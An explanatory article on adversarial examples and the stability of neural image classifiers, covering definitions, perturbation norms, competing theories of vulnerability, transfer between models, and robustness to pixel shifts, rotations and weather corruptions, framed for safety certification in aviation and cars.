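# Adversarial examples and the stability of image classifiers in safety certification

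## What are adversarial examples, and what does stability mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and add a pattern too faint for a person to notice, which makes the classifier label it as a different object. Weather, lighting and a shifted camera can also change the label without an attacker. A classifier is stable around a picture if its label stays the same for every change of a stated kind and size.

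Safety authorities care about this because manufacturers want to put neural networks into vehicles and aircraft. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using labelled examples. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, uses runway detection to show why such programs are hard to specify. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers train the network on millions of images instead, hoping that the data will complete the specification. How the network behaves on images that fall between the training examples remains an open question.

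### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph is a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), uses the example of a 32 by 32 pixel picture, which becomes a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns that list into one score per class and reports the class with the highest score. Researchers often divide the pixel values by 255, so that black is 0, full brightness is 1 and one brightness step is 1/255.

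The lecture uses a toy linear classifier on a picture of four grey pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. For each class, the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant.

| Class | Pixel 1 weight | Pixel 2 weight | Pixel 3 weight | Pixel 4 weight | Constant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
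| Ship | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

(The slide shows 61.95 for the ship, which leaves out the constant.) Dog has the highest score, so it is the predicted class. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, here 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15. When the margin falls below zero, the label changes.

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to cause a flip. It has one number per pixel, which is how fast a score rises as that pixel gets brighter. In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights. Subtracting the cat weights from the dog weights gives 1.3, 1.8, 2.0 and −2.0, so darkening the first three pixels and brightening the fourth reduces the dog's lead over the cat. After 109 brightness steps (two of the pixels reach black on the way), the cat scores 162.1 and the dog 161.8. The ship started as the runner-up but can never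 win, because the dog outscores it for every possible setting of the four pixels. The distance to a flip therefore depends on the weights as well as the size of the margin.

A neural network chains many such weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear operation between them. Its gradient can be computed layer by layer using the chain rule of calculus. The gradient changes with the picture, so an attacker typically takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

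### The 2013 discovery

Anyone would see a change of 109 steps, but tiny changes can fool networks that classify real photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture x and a chosen wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r such that the network labels x + r as l and every pixel stays within the valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used a standard optimiser to balance keeping r small against getting the network to answer l.

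They applied this method to AlexNet, a leading photo classifier of the time, and got it to label a set of ordinary pictures "ostrich". The distortion averaged 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale over 64 examples, or about 1.7 brightness steps out of 255. They chose the pictures they showed at random and did not select among the results. They built such an example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

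In their experiments on handwritten digits, one small network misread only 1.64% of its test images, but crafted distortions averaging 0.058 made it misread all its training images. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on those training images, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%, so a tester who tried only random noise would have passed this network.

Adversarial examples also transfer partially between separately trained networks, depending heavily on how much distortion the attacker may use. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples crafted against a network from the first half raised the error of the second-half network only to 5.9%. When they scaled the distortion up to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

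A second group, working in computer security, reached a similar method. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) described it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that went online four years later. They followed the gradient of a classifier's score to lower it, while keeping the altered input within a set distance of the original. They first made a linear classifier misclassify a handwritten "3" as a "7", then applied the method to malicious PDF files. Changes to a PDF don't have to be invisible, but the file must still work, so an attacker can easily add content but can hardly remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

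NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits both groups with finding the gradient method independently, and Szegedy and colleagues with the name "adversarial examples". The idea is older. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories that begin with deep networks, and point to work from 2004 in which researchers evaded linear spam filters by changing a few words in an email. The 2013 work showed that very accurate image networks fail in the same way, under changes too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, soon gave the definition still in use, "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The term "worst-case" matters most for safety work, because ordinary testing measures average performance.

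### Stability at one input

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to picture x, and S(x) for the perturbation set, the collection of changed versions of x under which the label is supposed to hold. The classifier is locally stable at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

The predicted class must score higher than every other class on every picture in S(x). A single picture in S(x) with a different label disproves stability, so testing many pictures without finding one does not prove it. There are also too many pictures to check one by one. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, each can take 17 values, which makes roughly 10 to the power 3,780 pictures.

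Some networks output a quantity, such as an estimated distance, instead of a label, and requiring an identical output would be too strict. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, allows a tolerance by requiring that, for every input x′ in a box around x, each output lie between a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x). Equivalently, the largest amount by which any output goes past either bound, over all inputs in the box, must not exceed zero.

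ISO/IEC (2023), the international standard on formal methods for neural networks, treats stability as the extent to which the output remains the same when inputs change. An engineer can then ask whether the output stays the same over a given set of inputs, or how large that set can grow before the output changes.

### How big is a small change?

Epsilon, the size limit of a perturbation set, is meaningful only with a stated measure of size. The two most common measures are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest movement of any single pixel value. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 means that no value moves by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, though all of them may move that far at once. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, calculated by squaring each movement, adding the squares and taking the square root. Under an L2 limit, moving one value further leaves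 less room to move the others. With a limit of 0.5 on a 3,072-number picture, an attacker can move one value by 127 steps, or all of them by about 2.3 steps each.

Converting between the two scales requires the picture's dimensions. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.7 in the 32-by-32 picture and 37.6 in a colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues removed this effect by averaging the squared changes before taking the root, so their distortions give a typical change per pixel. Two other measures are less common. L0 counts the values that changed, and L1, which Biggio and colleagues used, adds up the absolute changes.

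None of these distances matches how different two images look to a person. Li and colleagues show a portrait in three altered versions, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original. A viewer would hardly notice the shift, but the covered version is missing part of the face. Small L-infinity and L2 sets are mathematically convenient but leave out most of the image changes that occur when a camera moves. A perturbation set can take other forms. The ISO/IEC standard gives the example of all images produced by rotating an image of a car by up to 5 degrees.

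### Accuracy, stability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. It does not measure how the classifier labels images that differ only slightly from them, as the digit network with its 1.64% error showed.

A classifier can also be stable without being accurate. If we set all the weights in the toy classifier above to zero and keep the constants, every picture scores 1.1 for cat, 3.2 for dog and −1.2 for ship, so the answer is always "dog". This classifier is perfectly stable for any perturbation set, because no change to the pixels can alter its answer, but it is useless. Researchers therefore usually report figures that combine accuracy and stability. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a mathematical guarantee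 that no change in a stated perturbation set will flip the label.

Both figures still describe only a finite set of test images, and according to the ISO/IEC standard, a guarantee for one image does not carry over to the next. An aircraft maker is responsible for how a system behaves throughout its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. For a runway detector, these would include the weather and light it has to cope with. Aviation work distinguishes the ODD of the learned component from the operational domain of the complete system, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular format for describing both.

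A useful classifier also cannot be stable at every possible picture. If we start from a picture it labels "runway" and change one pixel value by one step at a time until we reach a picture it labels "field", the label has to switch somewhere along the way, and at that point two pictures one brightness step apart get different labels. Evaluators hope that a real camera inside the ODD never produces such in-between pictures, but this is hard to check because nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels a camera over a runway can produce. Engineers can state the valid range of each input to an air traffic collision avoidance system because each input has a meaning of its own, but a single pixel does not. So evaluators mostly check stability at sampled pictures, and they must separately justify extending the results to the rest of the ODD.

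Robustness is broader still and means acceptable performance under adverse or abnormal conditions. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods, defines it as maintaining the level of performance under any circumstances, and allows the output to change under a disturbance if the requirement permits it. The definition also covers behaviour outside the intended domain. The draft's example is a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany that has to handle Austrian German, a difference that no limit on perturbation size can describe. Writers use the term loosely. Vidot and colleagues, for example, define "adversarial robustness" as giving the same outputs over a region of inputs, which is stability in the sense used above.

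### Two meanings of "certified"

In machine learning, "certified" refers to a mathematical guarantee about a model's predictions, as when NIST lists certified techniques among the defences against adversarial examples. In aviation, certification is an authority's approval of a product after the applicant has shown that it complies with the regulations. Vidot and colleagues note that the correct word for a single piece of software inside the aircraft is "qualification". The effort of showing compliance depends on the design assurance level (DAL), aviation's grade of development rigour, which runs from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

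A network can have high certified accuracy without any authority having examined it. Product certification concerns the intended function under real operating conditions, and a theorem about changes of 8 brightness steps covers only a small part of those conditions.

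## Why can an imperceptible change flip a classifier's output?

Researchers still disagree about why such small changes flip a label. After Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, a common guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so their scores change sharply between training examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued a year later that the networks are too linear. Later explanations point to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, to patterns in the training images that people cannot see, to the limits of what training can find, and to the way networks pack information into limited space. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but some of their predictions differ.

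### Many small pushes in one direction

In a linear classifier, the margin over the runner-up is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so an attacker can reduce it a little with every value, as in the four-pixel example above. If each of n values moves by ε and the weights in this sum have average size m, the margin falls by

ε × m × n.

Many networks take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each made up of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the weights average 0.01 in absolute value and each number changes by one brightness step, 1/255. Changing one number shifts the margin by about 0.00004 on average. Changing all of them, each in the direction that lowers the margin, reduces it by about 5.9, which flips the label if the margin was smaller than that.

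Random changes of the same size have far less effect because they mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. Here it is about 0.015, or 388 times smaller than the aligned shift. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a smaller crafted change, as the digit network of Szegedy and colleagues did.

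In a 32 by 32 picture with the same weights, the aligned shift is only 0.12. The linear account therefore predicts that larger pictures are easier to attack, unless the weights shrink as the number of pixels grows.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The best attack on a linear model should therefore work on networks too. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel value by a fixed amount, epsilon, in whichever direction increases the model's error. With an epsilon of 0.25, people can still read altered images of handwritten digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, so the weakness does not require a deep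 network. A network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% of the crafted images, as one would expect if the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

The linear explanation is too simple if taken literally. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces of a network along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, packed more densely than in random directions, so the network is not one linear function over that distance. Small changes can still add up if neighbouring pieces slope in broadly the same direction, but this is a weaker claim than the original.

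### How far away is the boundary?

The decision boundary is the set of pictures at which two classes tie for the highest score. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) distinguished the amount of random noise a classifier tolerates from the distance to the nearest point of the boundary. According to later work summarised in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), the ratio of tolerated noise to this distance grows with the square root of the number of inputs for linear classifiers and some more general ones. The linear calculation gives the same square root.

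Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this relationship into a prediction that they could check. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to a picture, meaning an independent random amount from a bell curve for every pixel value, with standard deviation σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose also that the boundary is flat. The label then flips only if the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is longer than the distance to it. That part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels the picture has. If 1% of noisy copies get the wrong label, the distance must be the value that such a number exceeds 1% of the time, which is 2.33 standard deviations:

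d = 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23.

The full noise vector is much longer because it also has a component in every other direction. Its typical L2 length is σ√n, or about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour picture, so the boundary is about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. If the boundary depends mainly on about 3,500 of the picture's 150,528 values, an attacker can cover the distance of 0.23 by changing each of those values by one brightness step.

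So even a small error rate in noise means that there is an adversarial example nearby, at least when the boundary is flat. To keep such a boundary at least 0.5 away, a developer would have to reduce the error rate under this noise to about 3 in 10 million. It is hard to show a rate that low by testing with random noise. If a tester tries 1,000 noisy copies of a picture and sees no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, which only places a flat boundary more than about 0.27 away.

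Real boundaries are not exactly flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the prediction with trained networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used an attack to search for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The largest deviation came from a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add crafted examples to the training data. Its boundaries were further away than predicted. Adding noise of 0.08 to one photograph of a panda produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the noise errors for one wrong class do not give the distance to the nearest wrong class.

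One theorem about noisy copies of a picture holds for any network. If a given share of the copies get the wrong label, the typical (median) copy is no further from an error than it would be if the boundary were flat and the same share were mislabelled. The theorem does not cover the clean picture to which the noise was added. A classifier could err only on pictures more than about 39 away from the clean one, with the cut-off set so that 1% of noisy copies lie beyond it. Nearly every noisy copy would then be close to an error, but the clean picture would not. Ford and colleagues found that the distance from clean pictures to an error closely matched the flat-boundary distance in the networks they measured, but a different network could depart from this.

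### Are adversarial examples inevitable in large pictures?

Some theorists went further and argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples in high-dimensional spaces. One well-known theorem, from Shafahi and colleagues, treats each class as a cloud of pictures spread through the cube of all possible pixel values. If the classifier gives a class less than half of the cube, a picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with probability at least

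1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the cloud reaches anywhere. If a class filled the cube evenly, U would be 1. For a 224 by 224 colour picture and a distance equal to one brightness step per value, the probability would then exceed 99.99%.

Photographs fill the cube unevenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the smallest box that holds all the pictures of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average class occupied a fraction of the cube so small that U would have more than 1,000 digits. The formula then gives a probability below zero, which is uninformative. The classes were even more concentrated at higher resolutions. According to earlier theory by Pal and colleagues, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is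 concentrated in this way, and one must exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Nobody knows how to check that separation for real photographs.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, trained 192 networks on three datasets, and recorded how large a change they needed to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. As theorists expected, the required change fell as resolution rose. Part of the fall, however, comes from measuring the change as the average squared change per pixel value. A picture 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels a side, so this average would fall 39-fold even if the boundary stayed at the same L2 distance. The result still shows that an attacker can hide a successful change more easily in a large picture.

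Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimated in how many directions the set of all images that a network gives a certain label with more than 90% confidence extends. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until the network was confident. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the set extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. Most of the images that the network confidently labels "cat" look like static to a person. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, then every picture of a dog is close to it.

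They derived two predictions and tested them on 18 networks. As predicted, in networks with higher robust accuracy, the sets for "cat" and the other classes had fewer directions and lay further from random starting points. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 directions. The two measurements are not fully independent. If a network becomes confident after a small change to the starting noise, the sampled picture is still mostly noise, and a collection of such pictures will vary in nearly every direction. Their simplified mathematical model also yields distances much larger than a typical attack. Even a set that extends in all 3,072 directions lies about 7 away in L2, whereas changing every value by 8/255 moves an image only 1.7. The model explains why the distance falls as the set gains directions, but not why it becomes so small.

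### Useful patterns that people cannot see

The geometric accounts explain little about which patterns a network responds to. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposes that these patterns are real regularities in the training images. It defines a feature as any function that maps an image to a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Some useful features, such as the shape of an ear, are robust. Others are faint pixel patterns that correlate with the label "cat" across the dataset, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network uses both kinds.

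They tested this by training a network on pictures whose labels looked wrong:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until the network gave it that class, and changed the label to match. A person would see a dog labelled "cat".
3. They trained a fresh network on these pictures only.
4. They tested the fresh network on the original, unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

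If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the fresh network should have learned nothing useful.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on CIFAR-10. The lowest figure there, 43.7%, is the most convincing because in that version every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from the visible objects would give wrong answers on the normal test, so it had to learn from the faint changes to score well.

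The journal *Distill* published several replies, including ones by Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran. Goh measured how much the network could have learned from visible features that the alteration had slightly shifted towards the new label. This leak accounts for a small part of the accuracy in the random version, but it cannot explain the accuracy in the fixed version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks and found that a new network could not learn to classify from them, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable.

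### Stable networks that training does not find

Even if the data contain fragile patterns, a network could in principle ignore them. Goodfellow and colleagues had noted that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes, but that training is not guaranteed to find it. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved that for some problems training cannot find such a function if the developer fixes the network's size in advance.

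The proof uses an artificial problem in which points in a square are labelled 0 or 1. The correct label depends only on the horizontal position, in stripes that get thinner towards the left: 0 between 1/2 and 1, 1 between 1/3 and 1/2, 0 between 1/4 and 1/3, and so on. In the training data, the vertical position also indicates the label, because it is exactly zero for points labelled 0 and a tiny amount δ for points labelled 1. A small network can therefore classify every training and validation point correctly using only the vertical position. An attacker can then flip the network's output by shifting a point vertically by δ, which does not change the correct label.

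A stable network would have to switch its output from each stripe to the next, but a network of fixed size can switch only a limited number of times along a line. Bastounis and colleagues' bound implies that a network with one hidden layer of 100 units must get at least one of 606 alternating stripes wrong. With enough data, every network of the chosen size is therefore either inaccurate or unstable. Adversarial training doesn't remove this limit, and more data makes the problem worse. A stable and accurate network exists for the same points, but its size has to grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues also proved that for some training problems, a best-fitting network exists but no algorithm can compute it with a probability above one half.

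The vertical position is a useful non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, so the two accounts are compatible. But the theorem is about problems that the mathematicians constructed, and nobody has shown that recognising a runway resembles telling ever thinner stripes apart. Developers can also choose a larger network when they have more data. The theorem does show that training a fixed network on more data is not guaranteed to eventually make it stable.

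*Feature Averaging*, a 2024 paper, describes a more specific way training can miss a stable solution. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, tends to blend the separate features of a class into an average. An attacker can disturb this average with a smaller change than the separate features would require. Some networks could keep the features apart and have perfect robust accuracy on the same data, but gradient descent does not produce them.

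### Too many concepts in too few dimensions

In 2025, two groups proposed that the cause lies in how networks store what they have learned. Each layer of a network turns the picture into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers who study how networks work internally often treat each concept as a direction in the space of these activations. ResNet-18, a common network, has to tell 1,000 classes apart using 512 numbers. Only 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so some directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Strengthening one concept then also slightly strengthens or weakens others.

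Ordinary pictures activate few concepts at a time, so the overlaps have little effect, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 concepts each overlap with "dog" by 0.05 and an attacker raises the activation of each by 0.1, the activation of "dog" rises by 1, although the picture contains nothing dog-like. Small changes add up as they do in the linear account, but across concepts instead of pixels.

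In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, with one exception where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. For ResNet-18, they could test only this second effect, and only indirectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a layer's activations from a small number of features. It reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351.

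In a simple linear network, the overlaps between class directions determine the best attack. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used these overlaps to predict attacks in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, and the attacks they found by following gradients matched the predictions closely (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0). They then trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and forced the information for the ten classes through a narrow layer. When that layer had only two dimensions, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on uninvolved classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16.

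Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional networks, so overlap at the final layer cannot explain most of their vulnerability. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Why examples transfer between models

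Transfer lets an attacker fool a network without seeing inside it, by using adversarial examples made for another network. This would rarely work if networks failed for unrelated reasons. Most explanations attribute transfer to something both networks have learned, but differ on what that is.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features in the data. They trained five kinds of network on the relabelled pictures they had made with ResNet-50. The networks that learned best from those pictures were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they didn't fool other networks and a new network trained on them learned nothing.

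Stevinson and colleagues trained toy networks on data in which they controlled how the features were related. When the features were unrelated, networks trained from different random starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. Transfer rose to 33% when features appeared in pairs. When the data linked all the features in a fixed order, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. This result is compatible with the non-robust-feature account, because the data shaped the arrangement that determined whether an attack transferred.

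Adversarial training changes how attacks transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made on an ordinary digit network caused a 19.6% error rate on an adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that attacks made on adversarially trained networks work more widely because these networks rely more on the visible parts of objects, which many other networks also use. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found weak transfer between ordinary classifiers and stronger transfer among adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed.

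Whether an attack transfers between networks also depends on what origins they share. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, another 2026 paper, studied classifiers that recognise manipulated images. One attack transferred best between detectors with the same underlying architecture, and another between detectors with the same pretraining and data. A failed transfer may therefore mean only that the tester chose an unsuitable source network. A second network meant to catch the first one's errors may also fail on the same picture if both started from the same pretrained model.

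### Predictions that separate the accounts

The number of pixels is not the whole cause, because the content of the training pictures also affects robustness when their size is fixed. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each CIFAR-10 training picture, starting from an unrelated one, so that it kept only what an adversarially trained network responded to. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy on normal test pictures. When they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had almost none. However, the robustness in this experiment came originally from the adversarially trained network.

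Stevinson and colleagues found an exception to the linear account's prediction that any linear network with enough inputs is vulnerable. When their linear toy network had one dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any size of change they tried. To change the output, an attacker had to add so much evidence for another class that the correct answer changed as well. Every input in that problem was evidence for some class, which is not true of every pixel in a photograph. Linearity explains how small changes to the inputs add up, but to be vulnerable, a network must also give weight to patterns that people consider irrelevant.

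The superposition account predicts that a network will become more stable if it stores the same concepts with less overlap, even when the pictures and their resolution stay the same. Testing this prediction would be the most direct way to distinguish the account from those based on data and dimension. Gorton and Lewis could not test it on a real image network because they had no way to change the overlap directly. Adversarial training reduces overlap, but it also changes which features the network uses, so it cannot show which change made the network more stable.

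## Do ordinary changes in weather, light and viewpoint flip outputs too?

Changes in weather, light and viewpoint usually alter pixels much more than adversarial perturbations do, but they aren't chosen to push an image across the decision boundary, so researchers mostly measure how often such changes flip the output.

In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start from a list of thirty factors that degrade a car camera's images, including lens scratches, dirt, ageing electronics, low light, a saturated sensor and distortion from the curved windscreen. They sort the factors into five groups and remove impossible combinations, which leaves between 12 and 108 combinations per group. Crossing all five groups would give about 80 million combinations, so testers have to choose which ones to test.

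### Shifts of a single pixel

Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is about the mildest change a camera can produce, and a person cannot see it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this shift on six networks with 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. They fixed the shift in advance rather than searching for a harmful one.

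The result depended heavily on how the photographs were prepared. One version of the test cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it to fit the network and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. Three networks from one software library changed their label for 6% to 7% of the photographs. Another version shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels and placed it on a black background. The same networks then changed their label for 18% to 20% of the photographs, and a ResNet-50 from a second library did so for 29%. The often-repeated figure of 30% therefore comes from pictures that look unlike the training data.

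These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture. A shift can still change the label because the networks also drop positions from layer to layer, for instance by keeping every second one. Suppose a detector responds only when a wheel is exactly centred under it. If the wheel sits at an even position, the network keeps the response, but after a one-pixel shift it discards it. One of the six networks ends up keeping only one in 60 positions in each direction, so its design guarantees an unchanged result for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts. Developers train on randomly placed crops to compensate, but Azulay and Weiss argue that the networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures that resemble the training set.

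Newer networks are more stable under small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel window across a 256-pixel photograph. Each one-pixel step removes a column of pixels at one edge and adds a new one at the other. They measured how often a random shift changed the label and how often at least one of the allowed shifts did.

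| Network | Size 1, random shift | Size 1, worst shift | Size 9, random shift | Size 9, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 12.3% |

Each figure is the share of 1,000 photographs whose label changed after a shift of the given number of pixels. ResNet-50 is the oldest design here. DINOv2 was trained on a very large image collection, and its labels change about half as often as ResNet-50's. AFC is a convolutional network whose designers used sampling theory to remove the thinning problem.

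The paper's headline figure, a significant change for about 40% of images, refers to the network's activations just before it chooses a label. Shifman and Weiss used these activations to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For DINOv2, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar in 38% of cases. That could matter to a developer who builds a distance estimator or a planner on those activations, but the label usually stays the same.

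They also proposed a repair that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the input image, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring crop, which is usually the same before and after a small shift. With this rule, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for about 1.3% of photographs, but the rule lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 percentage points.

Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compare them, have the same weakness. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) found that two small transformers kept the same label after 84% and 91% of random whole-pixel shifts. After a redesign, both figures exceeded 99% with almost no change in accuracy, though the new networks need more computation. Unlike shifts in real camera images, the shifts in this test wrap around, so pixels that leave on the right reappear on the left.

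### Rotations, unusual poses and corrupted photographs

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a grid of combined rotations and shifts, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. An ordinary ImageNet classifier lost more than half its accuracy when scored on the worst combination for each photograph. Even a few random tries lowered accuracy considerably, so an unlucky viewpoint can do much of the damage an attacker would. A 30-degree rotation is large for a camera on a car, but a banking aircraft reaches it easily.

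Turning an object relative to the camera can also change a classifier's output. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, from all angles. A network that recognised the objects in their usual poses mislabelled them in 97% of all possible poses. Of the poses it got wrong, 99.4% were also misclassified by a ResNet-50. The 97% figure is a poor guide to how often a network fails on the road, because a bus takes most of the possible poses only in a crash. *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) repeated the test on 38 later networks. Accuracy fell by 29.5% on average compared with upright objects, and by 14.5% for the best network, which had trained on far more photographs than most.

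The usual test for weather and camera faults is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, motion blur, snow, frost and fog, to the ImageNet test photographs at five strengths each. The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, which is set at 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored about 77. Much of that advantage came from making fewer errors on clean photographs. Its errors rose at least as much as AlexNet's when the photographs were corrupted.

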